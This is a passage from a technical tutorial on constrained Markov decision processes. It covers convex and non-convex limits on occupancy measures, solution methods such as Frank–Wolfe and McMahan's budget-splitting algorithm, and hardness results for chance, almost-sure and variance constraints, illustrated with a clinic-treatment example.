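If $g(\rho_1)$ and $g(\rho_2)$ are both at most zero, so is the right-hand side, and the mixture also satisfies $g(\rho)\le0$. A concave function satisfies the reverse inequality, so a lower bound on a concave function is also a convex constraint.

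*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) gives several examples of nonlinear constraints that are convex. A cap on the distance from an expert's occupancy measure makes the agent imitate the expert. A cap like this is also useful when the designer's model is reliable only near a familiar policy. A floor on the entropy $-\sum\rho\log\rho$, which is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly, promotes exploration. If the designer knows only that the true cost lies in a given set, a cap on the worst-case cost over that set is also convex.

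Suppose the clinic currently tosses a coin for each patient, so that $x=y=0.25$, and the manager wants the new occupancy measure within Euclidean distance 0.2 of the current one. The distance includes all four entries of the table, treat and defer for each group, so the allowed pairs $(x,y)$ form a disc of radius 0.14. With treatment possible on half of all days, the best policy in the disc has $x=0.35$ and $y=0.15$. It treats 70% of group A and 30% of group B, for a benefit of 0.44. If the manager instead measured distance by the sum of absolute differences, the allowed pairs would form a diamond, and the problem would again be a linear programme.

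Reversing the direction of a constraint or an objective can destroy convexity. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) found in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that two learning methods share an objective function. GAIL minimises this function to imitate an expert, which is a convex problem. DIAYN maximises it to find a varied set of skills, which makes the problem non-convex.

The mixture must also average occupancy measures, not action probabilities. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, use a six-state MDP to prove that entropy is not concave in the policy. Another six-state example is a ball that falls through a first fork, then a left or right fork, into one of three bins. The left fork leads to the left or middle bin, and the right fork to the middle or right bin. One policy sends the ball left with probability 2/3, splits evenly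 at the left fork and always chooses the right bin at the right fork. Under this policy and its mirror image, each bin receives the ball a third of the time. But averaging the two policies' probabilities at each fork gives shares of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which have lower entropy. Choosing one of the two policies by a coin toss at the start of each run keeps the shares equal. These are shares over many runs, and a designer who judges the agent on only a few runs faces a harder problem.

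### The linearise-and-mix method

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956, reduces a smooth convex problem to a series of ordinary MDPs. Hazan and colleagues used it to make agents explore. To maximise a concave function $R(\rho)$, the planner starts with any policy and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of $R$ at the current occupancy measure $\rho_t$. The entry for each state and action is the rate at which $R$ rises with extra time spent there.
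2. Use these rates as rewards and solve the resulting MDP. Call the solution's occupancy measure $\rho'$.
3. Mix it in with a small weight $\eta$, so that $\rho_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\rho_t+\eta\rho'$.

Suppose the clinic's manager wants to spread treatment between the groups and deducts $x^2+y^2$ from the benefit. The objective is then $R=x+0.6y-x^2-y^2$, and the rates are $1-2x$ for treating A and $0.6-2y$ for treating B. The capacity limit is linear, so it can stay in step 2, which becomes a linear programme. The best policy is again $x=0.35$, $y=0.15$, with a value of 0.295. Starting from "only A" with $\eta=0.2$, the method proceeds as follows:

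| Round | $x$ | $y$ | Rate for A | Rate for B | Value | Policy to mix in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.250 | only B |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.290 | only B |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.293 | only A |
| 3 | 0.356 | 0.144 | 0.288 | 0.312 | 0.295 | only B |

The next round overshoots, and the value falls back to 0.287. With a fixed weight the method keeps jumping around the optimum, so the weight has to shrink over time or be small from the start.

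The rewards also have to keep changing, because fixed rewards fail here just as fixed Lagrange multipliers do for linear budgets. At the optimum both rates are 0.3, so rewards fixed at that point would make every policy that uses the full capacity equally good. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some objectives, such as entropy, there may be no fixed reward that singles out the right policies.

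To see why the method converges, let $\Delta_t$ be the gap between the best value and the value at round $t$. Under the current rates, $\rho'$ earns at least as much as the true optimum, because it is the best response to them. Since $R$ is concave, the linear estimate of the gain from moving all the way to the optimum is at least $\Delta_t$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore gains at least $\eta\Delta_t$, minus an error of at most $C\eta^2$ because $R$ is curved:

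$$\Delta_{t+1}\le(1-\eta)\,\Delta_t+C\eta^2.$$

With a fixed $\eta$, this bound shrinks geometrically until it reaches about $C\eta$. With weights of $2/(t+2)$, it falls in proportion to $1/t$, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes about ten times as many rounds. *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (2026) proves an explicit bound of this form for a more general class of problems. Zahavy and colleagues point to a faster variant that re-optimises the weights of all the policies found so far. In favourable cases, the number of correct digits in its answer grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

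Entropy's slope becomes infinite where an occupancy is zero, so Hazan and colleagues smooth it slightly. Their bound on the number of rounds then grows with $|S|/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 25 million rounds, each of which requires solving an MDP. In their experiments on two small control tasks and a simulated four-legged robot, the agent learned to reach the accessible states in far fewer rounds. But they compared it only with a random agent, so the experiments do not show how close the policies came to the maximum entropy.

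The same method can handle a convex limit by minimising the distance between $\rho$ and the allowed set. To maximise reward as well, the planner can add a minimum reward to the limits and use bisection to find the highest minimum at which some policy still meets every limit.

### Two alternatives: prices and projections

The linearise-and-mix method solves a whole MDP in every round. The primal-dual method in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes small updates instead. It maximises a concave objective under nonlinear convex limits when the transition probabilities are unknown. It keeps an occupancy measure, plus a Lagrange multiplier for each limit and each flow constraint. In each round it draws one transition from a simulator that can start in any state, then slightly adjusts the occupancy measure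 and the multipliers.

Such methods usually end up slightly exceeding the limits. Bai and colleagues compensate by tightening every limit by a margin that shrinks as the number of samples grows. They prove that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, give a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value with no violation in expectation. The best earlier guarantee of zero violation covered only linear limits and needed about $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples, though it did not require a simulator. The expectation is over the learner's randomness, so a single training run may still return a policy that breaks a limit. The proof also assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with slack, and reducing that slack tenfold multiplies the number of samples by 100.

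Bai and colleagues ran the method 100 times on each of three problems: a random MDP with 100 states, a 15-by-15 grid and a queue of up to five customers. In the queue problem, whose objective included entropy, the constraint values settled slightly below zero without the margin and above zero with it. The reward was similar in both cases. All the constraints were linear, so the experiments tested the concave objective but not nonlinear constraints.

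The guarantee applies to the average of the occupancy measures across all iterations. This is awkward for neural networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) lists this and the need for slack among the main weaknesses of existing methods. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a penalty method whose guarantee applies to the final policy, but it needs about $1/\varepsilon^6$ samples. At that rate, ten times the accuracy takes a million times as many samples, compared with a hundred times as many at a rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

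When the model is known, Grontas and colleagues split the problem into two easier ones. Their algorithm first solves an MDP without the limit, adding a quadratic penalty for distance from a reference point. It then finds the nearest point that meets the limit, ignoring the flow constraints, and uses the difference between the two solutions to move the reference point. When the solutions match, they satisfy both the limit and the flow constraints. The final occupancy measure converges to the optimum without averaging.

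They tested it on random MDPs with ten actions and a cap of 0.2 on the Euclidean distance from a reference occupancy measure. With 5,000 states and dense transitions, the method took 10.45 seconds on a laptop. The general-purpose solver SCS took 984.81 seconds, and the commercial solver Gurobi ran out of memory. The method's solution was slightly worse than SCS's, with an objective of −1.52 against −1.54 (lower is better). With 100 states, all three finished in under a second, so the speed advantage lies in larger problems.

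If no policy can meet the limits, the algorithm approaches the policies that come closest to meeting them. That can be a poor safety fallback. In one 25-by-25 grid where the limits on collisions and path length were incompatible, the resulting policy appeared to randomise between taking a route to the destination that was not safe enough and wandering in an area without obstacles. A designer who wants the robot to stay put instead has to specify that separately.

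### When a mixture breaks the limit

Suppose the clinic plans a trial and wants a policy that differs enough from the current coin tosses to be informative. The manager now requires a distance of at least 0.2 instead of at most 0.2. The policies $(0.35,0.15)$ and $(0.15,0.35)$ both qualify, but an equal mixture of them is the coin toss, which does not qualify, so the limit is not convex.

Local search can now fail. Starting from "only B", with a benefit of 0.30, it shifts treatment towards group A until it reaches $(0.15,0.35)$, with a benefit of 0.36. Every small allowed change from there lowers the benefit, so the search stops, although "only A" is also allowed and yields 0.50. To reach "only A", the search would first have to accept policies with a benefit below 0.24. The linearise-and-mix method has the same weakness on non-convex objectives, because in general it is guaranteed only to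 approach a point where the linear estimate offers no improvement.

A single non-convex constraint can make a problem NP-hard. Suppose the clinic has $n$ equally common groups and treats someone from group $i$ on a share $x_i$ of days. The constraint $\sum_i x_i(1/n-x_i)\le0$ forces the clinic to treat all or none of each group, because $x_i$ is at most $1/n$ and so no term can be negative. If the manager also requires an exact total cost, finding any allowed policy means choosing groups whose costs add up to that total, which is the NP-hard Subset Sum problem.

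Constraints that each look harmless can also make the feasible set nonconvex. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) considers a designer who needs a single policy for several environments without knowing which is real. The occupancy measures for each environment form a convex set. But requiring the same action probabilities in every environment equates ratios of occupancies, which makes the combined set nonconvex. Requiring equal treatment rates among patients who meet some condition can cause the same problem.

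### Proving that a policy is good enough

For non-convex problems, planners can often prove a limit on how far a policy falls short of the best one without finding the best one. They solve a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every original policy and possibly more. In the trial example, dropping the distance requirement gives a linear programme with a maximum of 0.50. The policy with benefit 0.36 is therefore at most 0.14 below the best. Since "only A" reaches 0.50 and meets the requirement, it is optimal.

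Many non-convex limits contain products of unknowns, for which a standard relaxation exists. If $x$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and $y$ between $c$ and $d$, the McCormick relaxation replaces $z=xy$ with four linear inequalities:

$$z\ge ay+cx-ac,\qquad z\ge by+dx-bd,$$
$$z\le by+cx-bc,\qquad z\le ay+dx-ad.$$

The first inequality comes from expanding $(x-a)(y-c)\ge0$, and the others are similar. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses these inequalities for uncertain transition probabilities and tightens the relaxation by solving further linear programmes to narrow the ranges. The bounds stay valid throughout because the relaxation never excludes a true solution.

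Branch-and-bound divides the problem into smaller regions and relaxes each one. It discards any region whose bound is no better than the best policy found so far. In the trial, no policy with $x\le0.25$ can have a benefit above $0.25+0.6\times0.25=0.40$, so the search can discard that half once it has found "only A". In the worst case, though, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

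Some problems avoid this because all the difficulty comes from one variable. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which deals with electricity grids and reservoirs, describes general branch-and-bound as computationally prohibitive for its model. But fixing one variable turns the rest into a linear programme, so a structured search over that variable can find the global optimum.

### Limits on variance

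An investor or an engineer may want a predictable total reward as well as a high average. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) studies this problem for processes with a fixed number of steps $T$. Mixing two policies that each satisfy a cap on variance can produce one that violates it. For example, a policy that always earns 0 and one that always earns 10 both have zero variance, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives a variance of 25.

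Even deciding whether any policy gives a total reward with zero variance is NP-hard. Consider a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8. With probability 1/2 the process stops immediately with a total of zero. Otherwise it passes through one state per number, and in each state the agent chooses to gain or lose that number. The variance is zero only if the total in this longer branch is also zero, so the gains and losses must cancel, as in $3+5-8=0$. For 3, 5 and 9, no choice works. A fast test for zero variance would therefore solve Subset Sum, and the problem remains hard even if policies can use memory or randomise.

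This hardness depends on the rewards being large numbers. If the rewards are integers between $-K$ and $K$, the planner can include the running total in the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most $2KT+1$. Over 100 steps, that factor is 2,001 for rewards up to 10 and about 200 billion for rewards up to a billion. The average total and the average squared total are linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged process, so a linear programme can find the lowest variance for any fixed average total. For an arbitrary cap on variance, Mannor and Tsitsiklis get an approximate answer by dividing the possible averages into narrow intervals and solving a linear programme for each.

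The problem is harder if the policy may depend only on the time and the current state, not on the total reward so far. It then remains NP-hard even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into an MDP with $n+m+2$ states.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that capping the variance of the total reward can also lead an agent with unexpectedly large early gains to seek losses later, to bring the total back towards the average.

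Unlike the variance of the total reward, the variance of the reward per step depends only on the occupancy measure. Suppose one machine alternates between rewards of 0 and 10, while another tosses a coin at the start and then gives either 0 or 10 at every step. Both give 10 on half of all steps on average, so the variance per step is 25 for each. Over 100 steps, however, the total reward is always 500 for the first machine and either 0 or 1,000 for the second.

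A cap on the per-step variance is still non-convex, but the difficulty again comes from one unknown number, here the mean. Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, minimise $\beta$ times the long-run variance minus the mean $\mu$. They replace the unknown mean with a guess $y$, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP and overstates the variance by exactly $(y-\mu)^2$. Solving each MDP also rules out better policies with means in a certain interval, so the search can discard that interval.

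In a stock-control problem with 120 policies, this search solved six MDPs to find the global minimum of 4.500. An earlier local method could stop at 5.376 or 6.382, 19% or 42% worse, and its results were even worse in larger warehouses. Xia and Ma's worst-case bound is $2|D|+1$ MDPs for $|D|$ policies, no better than trying every policy. An approximate answer takes much less computation, because a guess that misses the true mean by $\delta$ adds only $\beta\delta^2$ to the objective. With rewards spread over a range of 10 and $\beta=10$, about 160 evenly spaced guesses are enough for an error of 0.01, however many states there are.

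### How much success in practice proves

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and engineers often get good results from local search on non-convex problems. For a particular application, the most convincing evidence is a proven optimality gap on its own problems. If a policy earns a reward of 98 and a relaxation proves that no policy can earn more than 100, the loss is at most 2%, even if the problem class is NP-hard. *Scalable Global Optimization for AC-OPF via Quadratic Convex Relaxation and Branch-and-Bound* (2025) describes this comparison as common in power grid optimisation. When the constraints are convex but the objective is not, Zahavy and colleagues' Lagrangian approach can also give upper and lower bounds, though the gap between them may be wide.

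Agreement between repeated searches is weaker evidence, because in the clinic's trial a hundred searches that all start near "only B" would agree on 0.36. The tests also need to cover the settings that will be used in practice. Xia and Ma found a single local optimum when the weight on variance was small and several when it was large, so a method that succeeds for an investor who is nearly indifferent to variance may still fail for a cautious one.

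A structural reason why a method works is more reliable than a record of its successes. Entropy is non-convex in the policy's action probabilities, but the problem is convex over occupancy measures, which is why suitable methods can still find the global optimum. A designer who does not know which of several possible environments is the true one has no such guarantee at first. As data accumulate, probability concentrates on the true environment, and the problem approaches one whose occupancy measures form a convex set.

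## Limits that must hold in every run, and policies that may not randomise

A budget on average cost allows some runs to exceed it as long as others stay under. This works for a fuel bill, but a fuel tank needs a limit on every run, because a car that runs dry cannot use petrol left over from other journeys. Limits on every run are usually harder to plan for than limits on averages, but limits on averages also become hard when the policy may not randomise. In both cases the planner has to fit indivisible choices into a budget. Fast algorithms exist for the general problem, but they allow a small overrun.

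### Averages, probabilities and every run

Suppose a process lasts $H$ steps. Let $C_t$ be the total cost of the first $t$ steps and $B$ the budget. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, arranges the standard limits in a grid:

| Limit | On the final total | Anytime version, for every $t\le H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | $\mathbb{E}[C_H]\le B$ | $\mathbb{E}[C_t]\le B$ |
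| Chance | $\Pr(C_H>B)\le\delta$ | $\Pr(C_t>B)\le\delta$ |
| Almost-sure | $\Pr(C_H\le B)=1$ | $\Pr(C_t\le B)=1$ |

In a finite model, an almost-sure limit applies to every possible run, however unlikely. If costs are never negative, the total never falls, so a limit on the final total is equivalent to its anytime version, which applies after every step. The two can differ when the agent can win back some of its budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a car, with refuelling stations as negative costs. A route that burns 60 litres and then takes on 30 has a final total of 30. With a 50-litre tank, it meets the limit on the final total but breaks the anytime limit, because the car runs out of fuel before reaching the station.

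### Two days at the clinic

Suppose the clinic opens for only two days and may treat at most one patient. As before, each day's patient comes from group A or B with probability 1/2, and treatment yields 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B. Benefits are now totals over both days.

If the limit applies to the average, the best plan is to treat every patient from A. The clinic then treats one patient on average, for a benefit of 1.0, and no plan can do better because no treatment yields more than 1.0. But with probability 1/4 both patients come from A, and the clinic treats both.

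Under the almost-sure limit, we can find the best plan by working backwards. If the clinic treated nobody on the first day, it should treat whoever arrives on the second, which is worth 0.8 on average. On the first day it should therefore treat a patient from A, for 1.0, but defer one from B, for only 0.6. The expected total is $0.5\times1.0+0.5\times0.8=0.9$. This plan's second-day decision depends on whether the clinic has already treated someone. A policy that depends only on the day and the patient's group can't treat on both days without risking breaking the limit, so the best it can do is treat whoever arrives on one day and nobody on the other, for 0.8.

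Now suppose the clinic may exceed the limit with probability 0.1. It can follow the same plan, except that when a second patient from A arrives after the first, it treats the second with probability 0.4. The second treatment then occurs with probability $0.25\times0.4=0.1$ and raises the benefit to 1.0. No permitted policy does better, because cancelling its second treatments would make it meet the almost-sure limit and lower its benefit by at most 0.1. A deterministic policy can exceed the limit only with a probability that is a multiple of 1/4. Of these, only 0 is permitted, so the best deterministic policy still has a benefit of 0.9.

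| Limit | Best benefit | Probability of two treatments | Average number of treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Chance, randomised policy | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Chance, deterministic policy | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Almost-sure | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |

Neither limit is a stricter version of the other. The best randomised policy under the chance limit treats 1.1 patients on average, which breaks the expectation limit, and the best policy under the expectation limit breaks the chance limit.

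The linear programme for average costs can't express a limit on individual runs, because the occupancy measure doesn't determine how treatments combine within a run. For example, a clinic can treat a patient from A with probability 1/4 on each day in three ways that have the same occupancy measure. It can toss a coin for each patient from A, which leads to two treatments with probability 1/16. It can toss one coin in advance to decide whether to treat every patient from A or none, which raises that probability to 1/8. Or it can toss a coin to choose a day and treat patients from A only on that day, which makes two treatments impossible.

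Planners sometimes replace a chance limit with a stricter limit on the average. In the clinic, a probability $p$ of two treatments adds $2p$ to the average number, so keeping the average at or below 0.2 guarantees $p\le0.1$. But this reduces the best benefit to 0.2, a fifth of what the chance limit allows. The loss can also be tiny. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) simulated a battery in a small power network, with a 15% cap on the probability of excessive overload. The best policy under the chance limit earned 4.464, and the best mixture of policies under the substitute limit earned 4.455.

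### Choices that cannot be split

Suppose an operating theatre is open for eight hours. Three patients need operations lasting 5, 4 and 4 hours, with benefits of 10, 7 and 6. If the eight-hour limit has to hold only on average and the policy may randomise, taking patients in order of benefit per hour is enough to find the best policy. The surgeon always operates on the first patient and operates on the second with probability 3/4, for an average benefit of 15.25. The theatre then runs for nine hours with probability 3/4 and for five otherwise.

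A deterministic policy must accept or refuse each patient outright. The best plan is to operate on the second and third patients, for a benefit of 13, which leaves out the patient with the highest benefit per hour. Choosing patients this way is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

If the theatre must close on time every day, randomising doesn't help. McMahan and Zhu prove that for every randomised policy that meets an anytime limit, some deterministic policy also meets it and has at least as high a value. Every action the randomised policy sometimes takes must already be safe, so the agent can always take the best of them. The planner still has to solve the same knapsack problem, even when the MDP has one state, two actions and no randomness.

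Feinberg's *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian cycles* (2000) proved the hardness of deterministic planning under average limits in a different way. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current town picks one road out of each, so a traveller either returns to the start every $k$ steps or never returns. With a discount factor of 0.5, the discounted number of visits to the start is $1/(1-0.5^k)$ if the traveller returns every $k$ steps, and 1 if the traveller never returns. A three-step trip gives 8/7 and a four-step trip gives 16/15. On a map of four towns, a planner can cap this number at 16/15 and then maximise it. A deterministic policy of this kind can reach the cap only if a Hamiltonian cycle exists. A randomised policy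 may reach it without one, by mixing shorter trips with journeys that never return.

With two limits, even finding a policy that meets them can be hard. Suppose four patients need operations of 2, 3, 5 and 6 hours, and each of two surgeons can work for eight hours. One surgeon can take the 2-hour and 6-hour operations and the other can take the rest. But if the longest operation took eight hours and each surgeon could work for nine, no division would work. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no fast method can find a permitted plan in every case, even if a plan with very little benefit would do. If the limits apply only to averages and the policy may randomise, assigning each patient by coin toss meets both limits, because each surgeon then works nine hours on average.

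With a single average or almost-sure limit, the planner can test whether any policy meets the limit by computing the lowest cost. Even a single chance limit is harder. Suppose that at each step an agent can either pay for a precaution or risk an accident that would cost more than its budget. To keep the probability of overspending below $\delta$, it must choose precautions that remove enough risk without using up the budget, which is another knapsack problem. Xu and Mannor proved in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets one such limit.

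Designers may still have good reasons to rule out randomising. McMahan (2024) argues in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that deterministic policies are predictable, easy to implement and useful when several agents must coordinate. McMahan's example of a randomised policy is a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. An inspector can also rerun a deterministic policy and get the same decision.

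The loss from determinism is sometimes avoidable, because a policy with memory can often follow a rota instead of randomising. At a capacity of 0.4, for example, the clinic can treat four out of every five patients from A instead of deciding each case at random. The two-day clinic is too short for a rota, so the deterministic policy loses a tenth of the benefit.

### Adding the budget to the state

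Under an almost-sure limit, the planner can turn the problem into an ordinary MDP by adding the budget used so far to the state. In the clinic, one of the new states is "second day, patient from A, one treatment so far". The planner removes every action that could exceed the budget, and backward induction finds the plan worth 0.9. If an action is safe now but leads to a state with no safe action left, the planner gives that state a value of minus infinity, so the best plan avoids it.

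For a chance limit, Xu and Mannor also add the running total to the state and score each run 1 at the end if it meets the target and 0 otherwise. The average score is the probability of success, so a linear programme can solve the enlarged problem. Some learning algorithms also enlarge the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes one, Sauté RL, which adds the remaining safety budget and aims for almost-sure safety.

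As with limits on variance, the enlarged problem stays manageable only if few different totals can occur. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on random knapsack problems with 15 steps. When they rounded the totals and let the agent exceed the budget by up to 10%, problems with 100 steps took only about two seconds.

If the clinic must follow a deterministic policy under an average limit, whether it can treat today's patient depends on both the running total and what it would have done if a different patient had arrived.

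### McMahan's algorithm

McMahan's 2025 algorithm handles all the limits in the grid by planning with budgets for the future. At step $h$, an agent in state $s$ has a budget $b$ for the average cost from there on. It chooses an action $a$ and assigns a budget $b_{s'}$ to each state $s'$ that might come next, subject to

$$c_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b.$$

If the next state is $s'$, the agent continues with the budget $b_{s'}$. The budget remaining at the end must not be negative. Working backwards from the last step shows that the average cost never exceeds the original budget.

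The two-day clinic starts with a budget of one treatment on average. Before the first patient arrives, it can assign a budget of 1.5 if the patient comes from A and 0.5 if the patient comes from B, since these average to 1. It then treats a patient from A, which uses 1, or defers a patient from B, which uses nothing, so it has 0.5 left either way. For the second day, it assigns 1 to A and 0 to B. These choices amount to treating every patient from A.

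The only change needed for almost-sure limits is to replace the weighted sum of the possible next states' budgets with the largest of those budgets. For a chance limit, the planner includes the running total in the state, then counts 1 if the total exceeds the limit, so the initial budget is the permitted probability $\delta$ of exceeding it.

The best value from state $s$ with budget $b$ is

$$V_h(s,b)=\max_{a,\,(b_{s'})}\ r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s',b_{s'}),$$

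where the maximum covers all permitted choices. Dividing the budget is itself a knapsack problem, with the possible next states as items. A larger budget for one of them may raise the benefit there, but leaves less for the others. The algorithm therefore uses the textbook method for knapsack problems. It goes through the next states $1,\dots,S$ in turn and keeps track of $F$, the weighted budget it has already assigned:

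$$W(t,F)=\max_{b_t}\ P_h(t\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(t,b_t)+W\big(t+1,\;F+P_h(t\mid s,a)\,b_t\big).$$

After the last state, $W$ is 0 if $c_h(s,a)+F\le b$ and minus infinity otherwise.

There could still be exponentially many values of $b$ and $F$, so the algorithm rounds both up to multiples of a small unit $\ell$. By itself, rounding up could exclude a permitted plan. To prevent this, the algorithm also relaxes the final test by $(S+1)\ell$. Every plan that meets the original limit then remains available, so the value cannot fall below the true optimum. In return, each step may overrun by $(S+1)\ell$, and rounding the initial budget adds another $\ell$. Setting

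$$\ell=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+(S+1)H}$$

keeps the total overrun to at most $\varepsilon$. With 100 states and 50 steps, $\ell$ is $\varepsilon/5051$.

McMahan calls this a $(0,\varepsilon)$-bicriteria approximation, because the policy loses no value and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithm reports that no policy meets the limits only when this is true, but in such cases it may instead return a policy that exceeds them by at most $\varepsilon$.

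For chance limits, the tolerance is added to both $B$ and $\delta$, giving $\Pr(C_H>B+\varepsilon)\le\delta+\varepsilon$. Suppose the clinic wants a deterministic policy with $\delta=0.1$ and sets $\varepsilon=0.15$. The algorithm may then return the plan that treats both patients when both come from A and exactly one otherwise. This plan has a benefit of 1.15, compared with 0.9 for the best permitted plan, but it exceeds the limit with probability 0.25. The tolerance therefore has to be small compared with $\delta$.

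With $m$ limits, $A$ actions and costs that vary by at most $\Delta$ per step, the running time is

$$O\Big(H^{6m+1}\,S^{4m+2}\,A\,(\Delta/\varepsilon)^{3m}\Big).$$

This bound is polynomial if $m$ is fixed and the costs are not too large, but it grows exponentially with $m$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 8 for one limit, by 64 for two and by about a billion for ten. Even with one limit, two actions, 100 states, 50 steps and $\varepsilon$ as large as $\Delta$, the bound exceeds $10^{24}$. This is a worst-case figure. In McMahan's test on knapsack problems, the algorithm ran faster than the textbook approximation method and almost always stayed within budget. Knapsack problems are among the simplest kinds of constrained MDP, so the test is weak evidence about larger planning problems.

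### Why the overrun remains

The theoretical result settled three questions that, according to McMahan, had been open for over a decade. It showed that, provided the number of limits is fixed, polynomial-time approximation is possible for chance limits, for deterministic policies under several average limits, and for combinations of different kinds of limit.

An algorithm that never exceeded the limits would have to find a permitted plan for the two surgeons whenever one existed, and no polynomial-time algorithm can do that unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from long numbers. If every operation lasts a whole number of minutes, any overrun is at least a minute, so McMahan's algorithm solves the surgeons' problem exactly with its allowed overrun set below a minute. But its running time then grows with the number of minutes, and each extra digit can multiply that number by ten.

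With a single average, almost-sure or anytime limit, a planner can avoid the overrun by giving up a little value. McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds a deterministic policy that meets the limit with no overrun and has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best, in polynomial time if the rewards are not too large. The algorithm tracks the future value still required, rather than the remaining cost budget, and looks for the lowest-cost way to achieve it. Rounding therefore lowers the value slightly but never pushes the cost over budget.

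Another way to avoid an overrun is to subtract $\varepsilon$ from the budget in advance. McMahan and Zhu point out that the guarantee is then relative only to the best policy for the smaller budget, which may be much worse than the best policy for the full budget. With a budget of 0.99 treatments, the two-day clinic can't treat anyone under an almost-sure limit, so the guaranteed benefit falls from 0.9 to zero.

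NP-hardness explains the exponential dependence on the number of limits. A planner can require an agent to visit every town on a map of $n$ towns, with one limit for each town and only enough time to visit each once. Any permitted policy then traces a route through all the towns without repeats, and deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard. Allowing small violations of the limits doesn't make the problem easier, because the agent either visits a town or doesn't. Linear programmes can handle thousands of limits only because those limits apply to averages and the policy may randomise.

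### Limits on what is still to come

A designer may want a stricter constraint than a limit on the average cost from the start, but not a guarantee for every run. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the average future cost to stay within a limit after every history that can occur. A robot that has reached a crowded corridor must have a low risk of collision from that point on, however safe the rest of its journey was. The doctor sent to one of two towns by a coin toss would have to meet the treatment limit in whichever town the coin selects.

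Under these limits, a policy can earn more by using memory. Suppose a robot enters a corridor from either a ward or a storeroom, with equal probability. Running down the corridor earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in the ward and 1 in the storeroom and the corridor. If the policy depends only on the current state, the robot can never run, because running after leaving the ward would break the ward's limit. If the policy also depends on where the robot came from, the robot can run after leaving the storeroom and so earn 1 in half of all cases.

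Memory also makes the computation easier. Gan and Mandal prove that finding an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, even if the policy may slightly exceed the limits. For policies with memory, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within any chosen tolerance of the best value and of each limit. For each state, the algorithm approximates the set of pairs of future reward and future cost that permitted policies can achieve. The agent then stores one such pair as its target, rather than the whole history, and at each step uses it to set the action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state.

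### Goals judged on a few runs

The convex objectives of the previous section, such as entropy, also depend on whether one averages over runs. Suppose a robot tosses a coin, enters one of two rooms and stays there. Over many runs it spends half its time in each room, which maximises the entropy of the average. But in any single run it sees only one room, and the entropy of that run is zero. For a convex function $F$ of the observed shares $\hat\rho$, the general relation is

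$$\mathbb{E}[F(\hat\rho)]\ \ge\ F(\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho]),$$

with equality if $F$ is linear, which is why the distinction doesn't matter for ordinary rewards. Mutti and colleagues, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022), point out that research usually optimises the right-hand side, although in practice the target is the left-hand side, over a finite number of runs. As the number of runs grows, the observed shares approach their average and the gap closes, so the usual method suits a fleet of thousands of robots better than a single one.

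Memory also helps when each run is judged on its own. If both rooms open off the same corridor, a robot that must divide its time evenly between them has to remember which one it visited last. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) compares policies with and without memory on this kind of objective.

*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) proves, by a short reduction from Subset Sum, that optimising a convex objective for a single run is NP-hard. Suppose an agent sees the numbers 3, 5 and 9 one at a time, takes or leaves each, and wants to minimise the squared difference between its total and 10. No selection adds up to 10, so the difference is never zero in a single run. If only the average total counts, the agent can take each number with probability 10/17, which makes the average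 exactly 10.

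## Fairness criteria and the constraints they produce

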